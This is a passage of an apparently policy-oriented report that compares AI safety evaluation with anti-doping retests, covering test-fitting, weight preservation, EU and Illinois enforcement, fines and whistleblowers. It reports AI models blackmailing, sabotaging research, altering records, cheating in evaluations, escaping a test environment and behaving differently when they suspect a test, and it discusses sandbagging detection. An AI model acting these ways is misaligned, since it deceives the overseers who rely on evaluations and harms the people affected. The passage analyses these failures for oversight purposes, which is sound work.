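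*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gave a fuller account. Anthropic had generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests and used scenarios of this kind to train Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. The researchers also tried several kinds of training on an older model, Sonnet 4, and measured how often it then blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

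| Training given to Sonnet 4 | Harmful actions on the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Imitation scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this training | about 1% |

This training worked on the scenarios it imitated but did not improve results on a broader, held-out audit of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, lowered the test rate by as much and produced the best overall result on the audit.

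By this report's definition, training on the imitation scenarios fitted the model to the test, because its test result improved much more than its underlying behaviour. But the training was meant to fix a real fault, and Anthropic later explained why it was a poor way to do so. The production model also improved more widely. Anthropic reports that the model's score for misaligned behaviour on an audit of over 600 scenarios was less than half that of Sonnet 4, though other changes in training may account for this. Kutasov and colleagues add that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

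Anthropic has not trained any later production model on these imitations, but it reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Models trained after the test became public may have had descriptions of it in their training data, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would have been in early 2025. In a follow-up with new scenarios, Anthropic describes AI agents that altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript.

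### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a urine sample, an AI model can behave differently because it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked unprompted in 16.6% of scenarios that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that also tested it, found that in at least some cases the model was more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports both findings in the system card and describes the problem as an urgent reason to make its scenarios more realistic.

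The company did not publish full results from these tests for Haiku 4.5. The programmer and blogger Willison quotes the company as saying the model had recognised the scenarios so often that the results might not represent its behaviour in a real emergency. The company later counted Haiku 4.5 as the first model in its run of perfect scores, which is odd given these doubts.

Models may also break the rules of a test on their own. In cybersecurity evaluations by the same British institute, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated without being prompted in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For example, they searched online for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise. Such cheating tends to make a model look more capable than it is, which a developer hoping for a low hazard score would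 not want.

No developer in these examples decided to deceive an evaluator. However, the institute concluded that a model's tendency to cheat depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and Anthropic suspects that its own safety training made Sonnet 4.5 more alert to tests. Even a developer that causes such a tendency unintentionally becomes responsible for a misleading score once it knows about the tendency and publishes the score without mentioning it.

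### How a hidden case could come to light

There is no known case of secret fitting, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A developer who succeeded at it would publish a low hazard score, just as a developer with a safe model would.

Rival companies could expose the difference, because each has tests the others have not seen. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's models and published the results. However, both had agreed to take part, and the exercise covered only models they had already released. An employee could also come forward, as the track coach did with THG.

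Researchers are developing ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trains five models, some of which deliberately do badly on certain tests while the others serve as decoys. A second team then tries to identify the sandbagging models. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test meant to distinguish concealed ability from real inability using only the model's results. This could help outsiders who lack access to the model itself, but the proposal relies on a highly simplified mathematical setting.

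Proving misconduct would be harder than finding a hidden hazard. Under anti-doping rules, a banned substance in both bottles of an athlete's sample is normally enough for a violation. If a model passes a known hazard test and fails a new one, its developer might have been dishonest, but test text leaked into the training data, narrow safety training or poor testing could produce the same results. An investigator would need the training records or a witness to identify the cause.

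## Whether the prospect of later tests would deter AI developers

An AI developer has reason to fear a later test only if someone still has the model and is allowed to test it, the developer broke a rule, and the penalty would still matter by then. Anti-doping rules meet all of these conditions. By late 2026, rules in the European Union and Illinois met some of them, but those rules mostly govern how developers assess and describe risks, so failing a new test doesn't prove that a developer broke them. Companies are probably more patient than athletes, so delay should weaken deterrence less. The size of the fine is a bigger problem, because an early release can easily earn more than the expected penalty.

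### Keeping the model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In some ways, weights make a better sample than urine. Testing uses up urine, so the IOC has to ration its retests, but an evaluator can test a model a thousand times without using it up. There is also no detection window, because a copy saved on the day of release keeps whatever dangerous abilities the model had then.

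In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes retesting possible, but keeping a model doesn't oblige a company to retest it or let outsiders do so. Models with published weights are the easiest to retest, because anyone can download a copy and the developer can't take it back.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to keep certain documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, the same period for which anti-doping bodies may keep a sample. The documents describe the model, its safety measures and the tests it went through. An investigator could use them to learn how the developer tested the model, but would need the model itself to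 run new tests.

The EU code also requires developers to protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. The duty ends if a more capable model is available for anyone to download. Guarding an old model until then costs money, which gives a developer a respectable reason to delete it.

The weights alone may not be enough for a fair retest, since the instructions, filters and tools around a model also affect what it does. An evaluator who tests the model without its original filters could find a hazard that customers never faced.

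Custody is another difference from sport. An athlete doesn't keep his own B-sample, but a developer normally keeps its own models and could hand over an altered copy. As a precaution, the developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the model on the day of release. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. The regulator could use it to detect a substitution without the developer having to reveal the model on release, though it wouldn't stop the developer from deleting the original.

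### Who may test it

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces it for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

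The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of which covered safety, security and independent evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had requested more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

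Outside researchers also have some access. Under the EU code, a developer gives independent evaluators free use of the most capable version on the market and of the version with the fewest safety measures. The developer also lets them read the model's reasoning where available. It can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But these promises cover models on the market, so they may not help an evaluator who wants to test a withdrawn model.

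Not every developer has made them, either. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta had not signed, and Elon Musk's X had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. New York requires only a single audit, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, and can do so without retesting a model. An earlier version of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, let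 developers forbid auditors to copy or keep materials. Under such a ban, auditors could not build up a store of old models.

Having few companies to oversee gives regulators one advantage over anti-doping agencies, which have to choose among thousands of athletes. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Office could therefore plausibly retest at least one old model from every company each year, but it would still need a reason to spend money on models that hardly anyone uses.

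### Which rule would the developer have broken?

Whether a developer has broken the AI rules depends mainly on how much care it took and how honest its reports were, whereas a banned substance in an athlete's sample is normally enough to establish a doping violation.

The EU code comes closest to a ban on fitting a model to a test. Signatories agree not to train a model on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. A developer probably would not break this promise by training on a public test, or on its own staff's imitations of an evaluator's questions.

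Disclosure may cover some of these other cases. The code requires developers to tell the AI Office about the limitations of their safety measures. Samwald and colleagues give the example of training on undesirable behaviour in a way that makes future instances harder to identify. Something very close to this happened when Anthropic trained models on imitations of its blackmail test. The company could do the same again under the code, but it would have to explain the drawback.

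From 1 January 2027, Illinois law also prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The earlier version of the bill excused good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. In the EU, incorrect or misleading answers to the AI Office's requests can also lead to a fine. A developer that secretly fits a model to a test and presents the score as independent evidence could therefore be penalised for the false claim, even if the training itself was legal.

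If a model passes a public test in 2026 and fails a new one in 2029, the developer can say that its original claim was reasonable at the time. The new test might at least give investigators a reason to look for records or a witness to prove otherwise.

A later test may also measure something that the old rule never covered. The prohibited list in sport deals with this through open categories. The EU code also has broad categories, naming four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A new test of a model's hacking ability would clearly fall under cyberattacks, but a test for some unfamiliar kind of harm might not fall under any of the four.

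### Proposals for testing models again

The EU code already contains a limited form of retrospective evaluation. A developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for a model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a material improvement in evaluation methods. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or another exception applies.

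A better test can therefore reopen an old decision. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. But the developer only has to deal with the hazard from then on, so one that responds promptly may face no penalty for having released the model. That is probably not enough to deter careless releases.

In November 2026, the Future Society and two other organisations published an open letter criticising the EU's current system, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Verification might involve only repeating the developer's test, but to detect fitting,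 the EU would also need tests that the developer had not seen.

Industry groups have objected to outside judgement even when developers know the rules in advance. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, which represents technology executives, argued that the Illinois audits would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that enough specialist and accounting firms could do the work.

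TechNet's objection would be stronger against a test that doesn't exist yet, since developers can't know what standard they will have to meet. A regulator could partly answer this by using new tests to order corrections and reserving fines for concealment. But a developer that expects only a correction has less reason to be careful before release.

### What a fine would cost

Under the AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million. It expects a 30% chance of detection after three years and discounts the future at 10% a year. Its expected loss is:

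0.30 × €600 million ÷ 1.10³ ≈ €135 million

This is about two and a half days' turnover. The table shows how the figure changes with the timing and certainty of the fine.

| Chance of detection | Fine comes at once | Fine comes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | €180 million | €135 million |
| 100% | €600 million | €451 million |

Delay removes only a quarter of the threat, but it removes more than four fifths for an athlete who discounts the future at 25% a year and expects punishment after eight years.

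The fine is still too small to deter a profitable violation. If releasing a model a few months early brings in an extra €500 million in profit, the company would be better off even if it were certain to be caught three years later. With a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed about €2.2 billion, or 11% of turnover, to cancel the gain.

Fast growth could make the threat larger. If the company's turnover rises by 50% a year and the Commission bases the fine on turnover at the time of its decision, the maximum fine after three years is about €2 billion and the expected loss is about €456 million. But a company that expects to grow this fast might also gain more from releasing early.

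An order to stop selling a model may deter developers more than a fine. The Commission can restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and thinks that having to stop using a system could be more disruptive than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). If the company in the example earns a quarter of its turnover in Europe, losing three months of European sales would cost it €1.25 billion. With the same probability and delay, the expected loss of revenue is about €280 million, twice the expected fine.

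The penalties in Illinois are much smaller. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these penalties, since the law doesn't let private citizens sue. The accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so its deterrent effect depends mostly on reputation.

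Developers may also doubt that the EU will impose its largest fines. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Soares reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early, because the credibility of the rules depends on appropriate penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Nearly four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still asking companies for information, which was a cautious start by that measure.

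### Why a company might worry more than an athlete

Later tests may deter a successful AI company more than they deter an athlete, who may have retired by the time a retest catches him. The company expects to be in business for decades and can lose sales, contracts and investors because of something it did years ago. This argument is weaker for a start-up that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds. Like an athlete about to lose his funding, such a company may care much more about this year than about a possible fine in three years.

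Companies also release one model after another, and under the EU code a problem with an old model can affect a new one. The code lets a developer do less testing if a model is similar to, or safer than, an earlier one that has passed a full assessment. If the earlier model later no longer qualifies as a safe point of comparison, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped. A later test could therefore delay or complicate a current product, even if nobody still uses the model that failed.

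Potential witnesses are another reason to worry. Training a large model takes many people, and some of them will know what went into it. Suppose 50 employees know that their company secretly fitted a model to a hazard test, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% in the first year

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78% over three years

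Colleagues influence each other, so the true figure could be much lower, especially in a company where everyone thinks the practice is harmless. But 50 people would still find it hard to keep a secret for long.

The EU has made it easier for insiders to come forward. Engineers, contractors and others can report a developer anonymously through a secure inbox and then answer the AI Office's questions, according to Help Net Security. The EU code lists protection from retaliation as a sign of a healthy company culture. Illinois also protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 as the year the duties begin, while the National Law Review gives 2028.

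A witness and a retest would each make the other more useful, as the track coach's syringe and the stored samples did in the THG case. The witness can tell investigators which model to test and what to look for, and if the model fails the test, the witness's account is harder to dismiss.

Finally, tests of AI models can improve faster than tests for drugs. Researchers write new scenarios in weeks or months, and don't first have to learn how the body breaks down an unknown steroid. OpenAI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified within two years of creating it. If hazard tests change as quickly, a developer might face a better one in a year or two, while its managers and most of its staff are still there.

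### Old models and early harm

The speed at which AI companies replace their models also weakens deterrence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 only two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that replaces its models so often may earn most of a model's revenue before anyone invents a better test. If the AI Office then orders it to withdraw the old model, it loses very little. To cause a significant loss, the finding would have to affect the newer models too, which is easier to justify if the company trained them the same way.

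An AI model may also cause harm before a test detects the hazard. In doping, officials can use a retest to give a medal to the right athlete, although that athlete has still missed the podium ceremony. If a model helps somebody build a weapon, a later test can confirm that the model was hazardous but cannot undo the damage. Deterrence therefore matters more in AI than in sport, because later correction can repair less of the harm.

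In July 2026, a system from OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in search of test answers. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security evaluations, after somebody had wrongly left the test environments connected to the internet. Both breaches happened during testing, so a rule that applies only after release would have come too late to prevent them.

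A developer that releases a dangerous model risks a disaster that reveals the danger without any retest, and the resulting lawsuits and lost customers might cost far more than 3% of turnover. That risk could make the developer more careful, but the deterrent would then be fear of an accident, and an evaluator's promise of future tests may add little.

Staff turnover creates a similar problem. The person who insists on an early release may receive a bonus this year and leave before the company has to pay the fine. Even if the company discounts the future at only 10% a year, its managers may behave more like the athlete about to retire.

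### Who should pay the penalty?

An experiment in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) suggests that making the people who push for cheating pay part of the fine helps reduce cheating. The IOC's anti-doping research fund paid for the work, but the problem also arises in companies. Wu and Bayer mention Volkswagen, where engineers designed the defeat devices and senior executives approved the scheme.

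In the main experiment, at the University of Adelaide, 248 participants played in teams of two, a contestant and a manager. Each team competed with another for a prize of 90 units over 20 rounds. The contestant chose how much effort to make, paid for it and received two thirds of the team's winnings. The manager made no effort and received the other third.

Before each contest, both team members said whether they wanted to cheat. If they disagreed, the computer picked one member's choice at random. Cheating made the contestant's effort twice as effective but carried a 25% chance of a fine, which was either 55 or 65 units. The contestant paid the whole fine in half of the treatments, and the manager paid a third of it in the others.

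According to Wu and Bayer's formulas, cheating was worth 5 units to the manager. A third of the high fine would cost him 5.4 units on average, so he should stop cheating, but a third of the low fine would cost only 4.6, so he should continue. Sharing the fine also makes cheating cheaper for the contestant. The model therefore predicted that sharing would reduce cheating if the fine was high and increase it if the fine was low.

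| Fine and who pays | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating | Contestants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, contestant alone | 50% | 61% | 42% | 80% |
| High, shared | 25% | 53% | 50% | 56% |
| Low, contestant alone | 50% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| Low, shared | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

Sharing the high fine reduced cheating by eight percentage points. The estimated effect grew to 11 points in the last ten rounds, but was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Sharing the low fine made almost no difference. Wu and Bayer then tried a fine of only 40 units, at which sharing should have been most likely to increase cheating. Cheating was five points more common when the teams shared the fine, but the gap shrank over time.

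The managers' behaviour is the most useful result for AI companies. In the main experiment, managers who paid none of the fine cheated in about 80% of their choices. When they had to pay a third of it, this fell to around 60%, with little difference between the high fine and the low one. With the fine of 40 units, the fall was smaller, from 86% to 74%. An executive who chooses a model's release date is in a similar position, because he gains if the model succeeds but the company pays the fine. Wu and Bayer also cite earlier theoretical work on corporate tax evasion, in which penalties for the chief financial officer reduced evasion more than penalties for shareholders.

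However, contestants cheated more when managers shared the fine. A regulator could try to avoid this by fining executives without reducing the company's fine. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, because it kept the total fine fixed within each comparison.

The experiment didn't test delay either. Participants learned at the end of each round whether they had been caught, whereas an executive might hear about a failed test three years after leaving the company. A company could hold back part of an executive's bonus for several years, as banks often do with senior staff, and cancel it if investigators later prove that he concealed a hazard. He would then have something to lose even after taking another job.

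### A held-out test now or an unknown test later

An evaluator can also surprise a developer today with a held-out test. If the model must pass before release, failing costs the developer early sales as well as any penalty. If the model fails only a future test, the developer has already earned the money from those sales.

Take the company that stands to gain €500 million from an early release and faces a fine of €600 million. Assume that whenever a test catches it, investigators can also prove misconduct. With a held-out test before release, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

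(1 − p) × 500 < p × 600

The chance of being caught, p, has to exceed about 45% to deter the company. If the test comes three years after release, the company keeps its €500 million and the fine has a present value of only €451 million, so even certain detection would not deter it.

A held-out test also protects the public when deterrence fails. If a developer submits a dangerous model hoping it will pass, and it fails, the model stays off the market. A test developed three years after a model's release can't prevent people from using it in the meantime.

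Held-out tests may not stay secret, because evaluators often run a model on its developer's computers, where the developer could record the questions. The EU code forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission, but an outsider would find it difficult to check whether a company had complied. Evaluators would therefore need to replace their questions regularly. Even with new questions, a model could recognise that it is being tested.

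Future tests have an advantage over held-out tests when today's evaluators don't know what to look for. Evaluators might discover in 2029 that models of a certain kind have a dangerous ability that no test in 2026 could reveal, not even a held-out test whose questions had stayed secret. Evaluators can combine the two approaches if they run the held-out test before release and someone other than the developer keeps a copy of the model for later testing. Storing a copy costs little compared with training the model, although whoever holds it would have to protect it from theft.
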